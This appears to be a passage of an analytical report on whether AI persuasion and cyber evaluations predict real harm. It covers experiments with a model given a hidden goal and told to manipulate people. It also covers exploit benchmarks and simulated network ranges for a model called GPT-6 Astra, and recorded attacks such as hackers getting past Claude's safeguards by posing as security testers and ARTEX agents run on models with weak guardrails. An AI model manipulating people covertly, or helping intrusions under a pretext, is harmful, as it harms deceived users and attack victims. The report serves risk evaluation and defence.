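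These results are still survey answers, and the researchers decided on the American vote analysis after the experiment. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in real politics. Open advocacy might make people more wary, so a campaign that hid its use of AI might be more persuasive than the AI in the experiments, though it would first have to get people to talk.

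### Whether manipulative models succeed more often

The British and election experiments mostly tested open argument. Google DeepMind, which has a threshold for harmful manipulation, also tested whether a model with a hidden goal could change people's beliefs and behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement.

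The researchers divided participants into three groups. The first talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false promises. The second talked to a model with the same goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive. The third, a comparison group, read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or putting part of a small bonus into the investment.

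In the policy discussions, 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other model. Yet the two models were about equally successful at changing beliefs and behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, and attacks on an out-group with more. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because a conversation is already going badly. But they still show that counting manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for measuring whether people change their minds.

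The results also varied by subject and country, and a single manipulation rating would average over those differences. Both models beat the cards most clearly on investments, where people became more likely to stake their bonus. On health, the model that wasn't told to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening existing beliefs. The cards worked unusually well there, so some of the difference between subjects may come from the cards rather than the models. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

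Instructing the model to manipulate made it better at strengthening beliefs about investments and at reversing beliefs about supplements. Akbulut and colleagues measured outcomes in the same session and then told participants about the deception, as ethics required, so the study can't show how long the effects of manipulation last.

### From one conversation to an electorate

The researchers paid people to take part in all these experiments, so they avoided a campaign's hardest problem, which is getting people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that it was unclear whether people would choose to have long political discussions with AI outside a survey. According to the 2026 study, messages across digital media differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

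Suppose a campaign targets 1,000,000 people with messages from a chatbot, and 2% of them engage in a proper conversation. That gives 20,000 conversations. If the conversation wins over an extra 5 in every 100 people, 1,000 change their minds. If 40% of those changes last, the campaign has achieved 400 lasting changes of mind:

1,000,000 × 2% × 5% × 40% = 400

The 5% here is a share of people, not a five-point shift on a scale from 0 to 100, which could leave everyone on the side they started on. The stated-vote figures from Lin and colleagues are therefore a better guide to this factor than the larger opinion shifts in the British experiments.

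In the next table, one factor changes at a time. All the numbers are invented except the 14%, which is the share of the AI's effect that remained in the 2026 follow-up.

| Case | Engage | Won over | Lasts | Lasting changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original campaign | 2% | 5% | 40% | 400 |
| Model twice as persuasive | 2% | 10% | 40% | 800 |
| People mostly ignore the messages | 0.2% | 5% | 40% | 40 |
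| Effect fades further | 2% | 5% | 14% | 140 |
| Chatbot that many people already use | 40% | 5% | 40% | 8,000 |

A persuasion score is evidence only about the share of people won over. Even a perfect score would not show whether 2% or 0.2% of people will engage, and that difference changes the forecast tenfold.

Four hundred people in a million is 0.04%, which would make no difference to most elections. It could decide a very close one. If all 400 switched candidates and voted, the margin would change by 800, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. A campaign can also reduce fading by contacting people the day before the vote, so that the effect has to last only one day.

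Rival messages, however, reduce the effect. In the experiments, one persuader had the participant's full attention, but a real voter also hears from the other side. Lin and colleagues found that models could win votes for either candidate, so two campaigns with equally good chatbots might largely cancel each other out. If the rival in the invented case persuaded 350 people, the net gain would be 50. The danger is greater where only one side has the technology or controls what people can read.

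### AI in real campaigns

It is much easier to document that campaigns use AI than to show how it affects votes. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters and other members of the public. They cite a July 2026 NPR report on political texting, Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models, and a case study by the company Convos of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Companies rarely publish case studies of their failures, so the Convos study is weak evidence that the method works.

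Even a complete count of AI-written texts and posts in an election such as the US midterms of November 2026 would not show how many votes they changed. The candidate who used more AI might have won because of a stronger economy or a weaker opponent. To measure the effect of a campaign's chatbot, researchers would need the campaign to choose at random which voters it contacts. American public records show who voted, so the trial could measure turnout directly, but the ballot is secret, so researchers would still have to ask people whom they voted for.

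Turnout may be more promising to measure. In the American experiment, the models made supporters of the candidate they argued for about 2.5 points more likely to say they would vote. But at least half of the participants had already put their chance of voting at 100%, and survey respondents often overstate how likely they are to vote.

Persuading people to act may also require different methods from changing their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues report earlier work in which information-dense conversations, the kind that best changed opinions, were less effective at getting people to take political action. A model that scores high on changing opinions could therefore be mediocre at getting people to vote.

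### Cheap messages and false identities

AI can help a propagandist a lot even if it isn't persuasive. A person running fake accounts has to write the posts, translate them, remember each account's invented biography and reply to strangers. A model can do all of this for thousands of accounts at once, even if each post is no better than the person's own. The operation is then limited by practical matters, such as whether a platform detects the accounts and whether any real users follow them. Tests that score the quality of an argument don't measure these limits or a model's ability to run many accounts.

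In fraud, too, AI could do more harm by helping criminals reach more people than by making them more persuasive. Suppose a gang sends 100,000 messages, gets 50 replies and persuades 5 people to pay. If AI lets the gang send a million messages and handle all 500 replies, it will have 50 victims at the same success rate. If AI instead doubles the gang's success rate with the original 50 replies, it will have 10 victims.

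A criminal can impersonate someone the victim trusts instead of using persuasion. A mother who believes she is hearing her son's voice on the telephone may send money without much of an argument. The criminal needs a convincing copy of the voice, and a text-based persuasion score doesn't measure whether a model can produce one.

Persuasive skill probably matters most in slower frauds, such as false investment schemes, where the criminal has to keep a victim's trust for weeks. In the investment experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, people who had talked to a model were more willing to stake a bonus on the investment plan they then chose. But the funds were fictional, and people risked very little.

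The fading of persuasive effects also offers less protection against fraud than against propaganda. A voter who changes their mind back before polling day has done no harm, but a fraud victim may lose money before having any doubts, so a model whose effect vanishes within an hour could still be very useful to a criminal.

Official fraud figures are a poor test of any of these possibilities. Authorities depend heavily on victims' reports, and many victims never report the crime. Those who do usually know how much they lost, but not whether a person or a model wrote the messages. Total losses alone therefore can't show whether a rise came from more messages, better imitation, more persuasive conversations or something unrelated to AI.

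### Little reach or little evidence

The lack of documented harm from persuasive AI has two plausible explanations. One is that the harm is small because most people ignore political messages from strangers, those who engage soon return to their old views, and rivals argue the opposite. In that case, a company that forecasts electoral damage from a high persuasion score will usually be wrong, even if the score is accurate.

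The other is that the harm is real but goes undetected. In the invented campaign, the effect on the whole targeted population is 0.04 percentage points. If about half the population already supported the candidate, a simple randomised trial would need roughly 25 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If an ordinary study found no effect, that would be almost no evidence that the campaign had none.

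Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by studying only people who are willing to talk. They could invite everyone to chat, then randomly assign those who respond to either the political chatbot or a conversation about something neutral. Among people who respond, the lasting effect in the example is 2 percentage points, which a trial with about 10,000 people in each group could detect. Researchers would then have to measure separately how many people talk to the chatbot in a real campaign. The second explanation is therefore testable, so it shouldn't be used indefinitely to excuse a lack of evidence.

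For messages from strangers, the first explanation seems more convincing. Even the best results come from people who agreed to talk, and most of the effect was gone within ten months. This is a reason to doubt that an outside group with a persuasive model could easily swing a national election, though it could affect the result of a close local one.

The argument is weaker for chatbots that people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that these conversations can change their views. A developer that made its chatbot favour one party wouldn't have to find an audience or hide behind false accounts. It could also influence campaigns that depend on its model by deciding which causes the model will argue for. Tests of what a malicious customer could do with a model don't cover this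 risk, because the company would be doing the persuading.

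## What cyber scores measure

Hacking is easier to score than persuasion because a model either gets into a system or it doesn't. How much a success proves depends on what the model broke into, what help the testers gave it, and whether anyone was trying to stop it. Cyber tests differ widely in these respects, from short puzzles to attacks on software that millions of people use, and GPT-6 Astra has taken every kind.

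### Puzzle challenges

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges. Testers hide a string of characters, called the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a small program, website or encrypted file. A model succeeds if it finds the flag, which a computer can check.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the most capable models on 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag test because models now score near the maximum.

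In SRE-Bench, one of OpenAI's newer tests, a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The test uses 262 versions of 19 privately written programs, so a model can't rely on answers it read in training. With four attempts at each version, Astra solved 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Puzzles leave out most of a real attack. AISI points out that even expert-level puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines, which can take human experts weeks. Unlike someone solving a puzzle, a criminal also can't be sure there is a way in, may lose access if someone notices the intrusion, and still has to make money from whatever is on the network.

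The testing company Irregular gave Astra 22 short challenges, some of them on evasion, the skill of getting past security tools unnoticed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% at evasion, where Sol averaged 51%.

### Exploiting known flaws

In a more realistic test, the model has to write an exploit for a real flaw that the software's maintainers have already fixed. Criminals write such exploits too, because many people are slow to install updates.

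ExploitBench contains 41 past flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model gets the source code, a short description and the maintainers' fix, but no working example of an attack. Government testers also used ExploitBench on another company's model, as reported in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The benchmark divides progress into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. OpenAI gives a model five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt reaches the last step, the model gets full marks for that flaw. Otherwise, its mark is the share of the 16 steps it completed in at least one attempt. The final score is the average over all 41 flaws.

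A high score can therefore include many unfinished attacks. A model that fully exploited 20 of the 41 flaws and completed eight of the 16 steps on each of the other 21 would score (20 + 21 × 0.5)/41, or 74%, despite finishing fewer than half of the attacks.

Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, so it must have fully exploited every flaw at least once. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents this as reaching the test's ceiling. In the system card, however, OpenAI says the result may have been inflated by contamination, which means that a model has already seen the test material, or something close to it, in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

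An attack on an out-of-date browser is equally useful to a criminal whether Astra remembered it or invented it. But OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns zero-days, which can't be in any published account, so a score that memory may have raised is weak evidence that Astra can find them.

OpenAI therefore built a replacement set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while producing far less text. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its attacks. OpenAI said it was reporting these flaws to the maintainers.

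According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the score fell from 100% on the old set to 39% on the new one, but the two figures probably don't measure the same thing. The 39% can't be the share of flaws that Astra fully exploited at least once, because 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8. It must be an average over attempts or include partial marks. If Astra had a 39% chance of success on each attempt at every flaw, it would exploit about 92% of them at least once in five independent attempts. The real figure would probably be lower, because Astra might fail every time on the harder flaws. The fall is therefore consistent with a lot of contamination or fairly little.

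Another benchmark, ExploitGym, has 869 challenges and gives no partial credit. The model has to run its code on a remote target, and an AI judge checks that it used the intended flaw, so Astra's substitution on ExploitBench would have counted as a failure. Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which makes it less likely that its lead comes from lenient scoring.

Grading errors can also make a model look less capable than it is. On SEC-bench Pro, where models look for flaws in browser engines, OpenAI found that the public grading program couldn't reliably trace an attack to its cause, which limited how high models could score. OpenAI added an AI agent to check the cause and told the benchmark's maintainer about the problem.

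Siddik (2026) notes in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* that cyber benchmarks vary in their tasks, the tools they give the model and their definitions of success, and that they don't estimate real-world risk. These differences make it risky to compare percentages from different benchmarks. In tests that start from a known flaw, someone has already done part of the attacker's work by finding the flaw.

### Simulated networks

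Cyber ranges are simulated networks that test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's range The Last Ones represents a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

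AISI said in July 2026 that its ranges, where these attacks succeeded, had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alert. The attacks also followed chains of weaknesses that AISI had built into the ranges.

AISI then worked with the security firm SpecterOps for five months to build a harder range called Zero Energy. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not deliberately build in a route for attackers. The network has single sign-on, a separate computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. A model starts without login details and succeeds if it obtains a credential that gives it control of the research part of the network.

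AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved it in all 11 runs that weren't cut short, and that its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, had solved it in all 12 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

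GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both sums are tiny compared with the profits of a successful ransomware attack, so computing costs would probably not deter a serious gang. But the gang would also have to gain access to the model's full abilities, find victims and collect the money.

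Zero Energy still lacks some important defences. No security team watched the network, and no person or AI responded to alerts. AISI had turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment.

The models also had an easier start than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let them reach internal systems immediately, although they still had no login details. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise". The result is therefore stronger evidence about what the models can do inside a network than about whether they can get into one.

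AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. This is reasonable as a claim about the models, which might do better with more computing or a human guide. But they might do worse against real companies, because the missing defences and the router error made this network easier to attack. The 23 successful runs were also all on the same network, so they show that the models can break into it reliably, but not what share of other networks would resist their attacks.

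The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably breach any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said that many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy. A small firm may have no security team, so the test's lack of defenders is realistic for that firm.

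Safety precautions can also make a test less realistic. AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests to match the tools an attacker would have. It restricted that access after agents took action against real people during a test, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. Zero Energy ran without internet access, so the models couldn't search for help online as a criminal's model could.

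### Attacking real software under supervision

For its most realistic tests, OpenAI gave Astra current, widely used software and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the work.

In the browser assessment, Astra took 29 hours to build an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to keep a malicious page away from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that the version Astra had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release that people use. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours.

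In the operating-system assessment, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and used one to gain full control of a machine within 12 hours. The attack started from an ordinary user's account, so a criminal would first need some other way onto the computer.

These results are much better evidence of zero-day ability than the 100% on ExploitBench, because nobody gave Astra a flaw to start from and the software was real. But readers can't calculate a success rate, because OpenAI describes only two of the several assessments it says it ran and doesn't say how many targets Astra failed to break. It also withholds the product names, sensibly, to protect users.

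Irregular's FrontierCyber test gives a success rate on 226 challenges. The challenges use real phones, databases, browsers and other products, and each has a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file. Irregular doesn't plant flaws in the products or suggest how to attack them. Some challenges use older software with known flaws, so not every success involves a zero-day (a previously unknown flaw).

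Astra solved 86 of the challenges, or 38%, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular had estimated the difficulty of each one beforehand.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the difficulty predictions were only a rough guide to what the models would struggle with. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* acknowledges that any single prediction may be wrong and recommends looking at the whole set. The zero on the seven Elite challenges also doesn't rule out some ability at that level, because a model with a 20% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about 21% of the time.

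Irregular's other main finding was that Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. Astra exploited a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the browser's content sandbox was switched off for the test. Under ordinary settings, an attacker would also have to escape the sandbox. Irregular works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), so it has little obvious reason to understate what Astra can do.

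FrontierCyber doesn't yet penalise a model for being noticed. Irregular says that future challenges could require a model to reach its goal without triggering alerts, which would bring the test closer to an attack on a well-defended company.

### How hardened is "hardened"?

OpenAI says Astra broke a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, while Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. Both can be right, because OpenAI gave Astra web access and let it work for up to 41 hours on one browser, whereas Irregular ran its tests without the public internet. They may also have meant different things by "hardened", a word testers use for very different targets.

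| Target | Protections in place | Missing or switched off | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench's JavaScript engine | Those of an ordinary release, where possible | The rest of the browser | 100%, with known flaws supplied |
| OpenAI's browser, first version | Some | Some protections in the official release | Broken in 29 hours |
| OpenAI's browser, official release | Those that users get | None reported | Broken in 12 more hours |
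| OpenAI's operating system | A hardened configuration | None reported | Full control within 12 hours |
| Zero Energy | Encrypted traffic, automated protection and others | Security team, some Windows protections, recent patches | Solved in all 11 completed runs |
| Irregular's "fully hardened" targets | Not listed | Not listed | No successes |

A model can reach Critical by exploiting zero-days in many hardened, critical systems without human help. OpenAI's two assessments are good evidence that Astra can do this to some hardened software. The experts pointed Astra at the official browser release but didn't tell it how to break in, so their help seems a minor exception.

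It is less clear that Astra can do this to "many" hardened systems. If "hardened" means an up-to-date product with its usual protections, Irregular's results support the claim, because Astra also found zero-days in a current phone and in the latest release of a popular database. If it means that every available protection is on, the published evidence covers only one browser and one operating system. The threshold doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or which protections a hardened system must have, so OpenAI could reasonably choose the broader reading.

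In its summary of the finding, OpenAI says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many "well-protected systems", but leaves out the threshold's requirements that the systems be critical and that the exploits cover all severity levels. Browsers are installed on most office computers, so a flaw in one could do a great deal of damage, but a browser isn't critical in the way a power station's control system is.

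Zero Energy is the closest published test of the other way a model can reach Critical, which is to carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish. The models were given a goal but no attack path, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools. The result came three months after OpenAI's rating and supports it, but the network had no security team, so it is debatable whether it was hardened in the sense that matters to a large bank.

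Astra's "Critical" rating is defensible on the public evidence, but it doesn't mean the model can break into any well-defended organisation. There is strong evidence that Astra can defeat the protections built into some widely used software, but much weaker evidence that it can get past people actively defending a network.

### Scores without safeguards

OpenAI and AISI obtained many of these scores under conditions that ordinary users don't get. OpenAI says its results on the newer V8 flaws reflect access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, rather than the default version of Astra. AISI tested the models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled.

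Turning Astra's safeguards off keeps refusals from lowering its scores, but the results don't show what a criminal with an ordinary account could get it to do. They will be more directly relevant if anyone can download and modify an equally capable model, because attackers could then use that model and avoid Astra's safeguards. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Haigh expects open models to reach this level during 2027.

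### Which premises the tests support

Forecasting harm from a hacking score requires five premises, and the tests best support the first, that the score measures an ability to hack. Contamination makes Astra's 100% on ExploitBench unreliable by itself, but Astra also beat its predecessor on privately written programs, recent flaws and real products. Memorization can't easily explain all of those results.

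The second premise, that the ability works outside the test, has good support for software because a zero-day in the official release of a browser is a flaw in the product people actually use. It has only partial support for networks because Zero Energy is a simulated company with fairly little activity on its network.

The tests provide only indirect evidence for the third premise, that the model adds to what attackers could already do. Astra solved a network that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't, and Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with the older model. Both findings compare one AI with another. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and a skilled gang might break into a network like Zero Energy without them. The gain could be larger for a gang with money but no experts, or one that wants to attack a hundred companies at once.

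None of these capability scores supports the fourth premise, that attackers will use the model and get past its safeguards. Testers chose the targets and removed many obstacles, so the scores contain no information about criminals' choices.

The fifth premise, that defences fail and damage follows, has very limited support. Astra defeated some technical protections, but nobody in these tests was trying to detect it, cut off its access or restore the systems it broke into. The tests also stopped once the model reached its goal, before the stage when a real criminal would steal data or demand a ransom.

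## AI-assisted attacks on record and whether cyber ratings predicted them

Records of real attacks contain evidence that test scores don't, such as which models criminals choose, how they get into systems and what damage they do. The records are incomplete because most come from companies and researchers who happened to notice an attack and chose to report it.

### Counting reports of attacks

By November 17, 2026, the website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) had collected 289 published reports of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or were reasonably suspected of using it.

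| Year | Reports | Reports in which AI did some of the attacking itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 |

The site grades the evidence for each report. It grades 146 as "confirmed", which means the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator says the attackers used AI and has evidence such as account records or recovered prompts. Another 110 are "strong", because a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as code that a model seems to have written. The remaining 33 are "suspected", because the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claims. The grades cover only whether the attackers used AI, so a confirmed report can describe an attack that failed or one that would have worked just as well without AI.

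According to a warning on the site, these are counts of reports, not attacks. Each entry is one operation, so a campaign that broke into 100 companies would count once, the same as a 2024 attempt to clone the voice of Ferrari's chief executive. The total also depends on how much attention attacks get. If criminals used AI in 1,000 attacks every year, and researchers wrote up 3% of them one year and 8% the next, the count would rise from 30 to 80 even though the number of attacks stayed the same.

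Security firms' counts can also mislead. CrowdStrike found 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike*. If that total includes every attack by a group that uses AI, a group that already carries out many attacks would add all of them to the count once it started using a chatbot to polish its emails.

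AI did some of the attacking in 16% of the reports from 2025 and 45% of those from 2026, as the last column of the table shows. Greater attention is a weaker explanation for this increase. Researchers may be more eager to publish such cases because they are new, but attackers have probably also changed how they work.

Many of the other reports have little to do with the abilities that OpenAI rates. They include a fake video call aimed at the engineering firm Arup and a romance scam that used AI images of Brad Pitt. A model can be very useful for both without being able to hack anything.

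### Espionage with Claude Code

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, for espionage. The campaign began in September and targeted about 30 organisations, including technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to do legitimate security testing. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese government had backed them, but the Chinese embassy called the claim "unfounded speculation".

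Anthropic said that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few major decisions. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and nobody has published an estimate of the damage.

Some security experts doubted this account. In PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, Dan Tentler of Phobos Group wanted to see logs and wondered why Claude complied with the hackers' requests so much more readily than with his. Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise thought such tools would speed up the work of a tiny fraction of attackers and probably lower their labour costs, but wouldn't change the threat much.

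Rudis's objection holds even if Anthropic's percentage is right. The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much more the hackers achieved with it. A state-backed group with enough staff might have broken into the same few organisations by hand.

### The ARTEX intrusions

ARTEX is free software that divides the work of a break-in among several AI agents. Its developer released it in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security testing, and took it down in October because criminals were using it. By then, other people had made copies. On November 13, the FBI warned that various attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reported that some had gone from choosing a target to gaining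 privileged access in less than three hours.

ARTEX has no model of its own but can connect to Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and several others. The FBI mostly found Flash models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on the attackers' own systems. According to the FBI, these models are fairly capable and cheap, and they show no obvious guardrails when someone describes the job as security testing.

The most concrete damage in the FBI's warning is the theft of personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. After compromising the backup service ConnectWise Cloud Backup, attackers also tried to enter more than 2,250 of its customers' Microsoft 365 systems. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the compromise "enabled access" to these systems, but the FBI's phrase was "attempted authentication", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX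 framework to automate attacks*. Microsoft blamed a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, according to Freedom Bunker's blog post *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026).

Researchers also found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that nobody knows how many belonged to criminals. The FBI did not name any hospital or government department that attackers had breached with ARTEX. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents attacking its decoy systems, but couldn't verify the agents' reports of success against other targets. Attackers' logs generally have this problem, because an agent can report a success that never happened.

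### A hundred break-ins for $5,000

Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen installations of Cairn, a free program for running AI agents, that criminals had left open to the internet, so he could watch their attacks as they happened. *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, describes what he saw.

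The most active attacker was a Chinese-speaking hacker who gave the agents instructions of fewer than 100 characters. From September 25, 2026, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops, and succeeded at more than 100. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 of AI processing, or roughly $50 for each successful break-in. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, so in less than a month the agents did around 2,300 hours of work on 100 of them, more than a full-time employee works in a year.

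What the hacker gained is harder to tell. Reuters identified the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins among the victims, but couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja said the attack had reached only a separate site with product support information, and Cummins was still investigating a site that another company ran for it. Another hacker Fagerland watched stole a large collection of credit card data.

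The hacker seems to have used DeepSeek and Claude Code, but TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that it is very difficult to determine which models the hacker used. Claude Code can also run other companies' models, so using it doesn't prove that the hacker used a Claude model for the attacks.

### Attacks with no human involved

In September 2026, Google's threat researchers said they had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets (Help Net Security, *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, 2026). On November 16, they reported seeing attackers find and exploit flaws without human involvement. The evidence came from an exposed server running exploit_agent, a system that analyzed updates to popular web applications to identify the flaws they fixed, then attacked sites that hadn't installed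 the updates (Help Net Security, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026).

The server also held data stolen from victims, and its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. The project was labelled a "pilot" in its settings, so it may have been an early trial rather than a mature criminal business. Google found that attackers' AI tools are fast but easy to notice, because they produce unusual traffic and leave recognisable traces in code. It also described hundreds of non-working AI-written exploits for two flaws in the programming language PHP. Defenders still had to spend time checking each one.

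### Stolen passwords, old flaws and zero-days

OpenAI's Critical threshold covers finding and exploiting zero-days in hardened systems. Most attackers on record didn't need that ability. Google saw them use stolen login details and target systems without the latest updates, as they had before AI. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers are mostly going after known, unfixed problems "with much greater speed and scale".

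Attacks on Japanese organisations followed the same pattern. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes three campaigns that the security company TrendAI examined. One divided the work among 44 agents. In another, a human attacker with AI help got into a mapping server that still had its default login details, and stole land records and email. TrendAI compared the work to "looking for unlocked doors", which AI lets attackers do thousands of times at once.

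There are exceptions. In May 2026, Google stopped a criminal group that had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit for a planned mass attack on a widely used system administration tool, according to OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026). Fagerland also saw Cairn agents move from a large company's well-defended application to a related control panel, where they found a subtle weakness after hours of trial and error. Finding the weakness took skill, but the agents succeeded by switching to a less well-defended target.

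IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that Google's count of zero-day exploits rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, and reached 22 in August. If the average of 11 covers January to August, the other seven months averaged about 9.4, so August accounts for more than half of the increase. OpenAI didn't release Astra until September, so it can't have caused the August jump. The count also includes zero-days that people found without AI.

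The recorded attacks may make attackers look cruder than they are. Google found exploit_agent on a server its operator had left exposed, and Fagerland and TrendAI also relied on exposed systems. A skilled group that uses AI to find zero-days is less likely to leave its systems exposed, and its victims may not notice the intrusion for months. The lack of more advanced AI-assisted attacks in the record is therefore only weak evidence that nobody is carrying them out. The record is still good evidence that attackers often need only stolen passwords and old flaws.

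### Which models attackers used and how companies rated them

The table sets OpenAI's main cyber ratings beside these attacks.

| Date | OpenAI's cyber ratings | Attacks and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | No model rated High yet | Espionage campaign with Claude Code begins |
| February 2026 | First High: GPT-5.3-Codex | |
| May 2026 | | Google stops a planned attack that used an AI-developed zero-day |
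| August 2026 | | Earliest ARTEX intrusions in the FBI's warning |
| September 2026 | First Critical: GPT-6 Astra (September 1) | Cairn campaign against online shops begins (September 25) |
| November 2026 | Critical: GPT-6 Cyber (November 5) | FBI warns about ARTEX (November 13); Google reports attacks with no human involved (November 16) |

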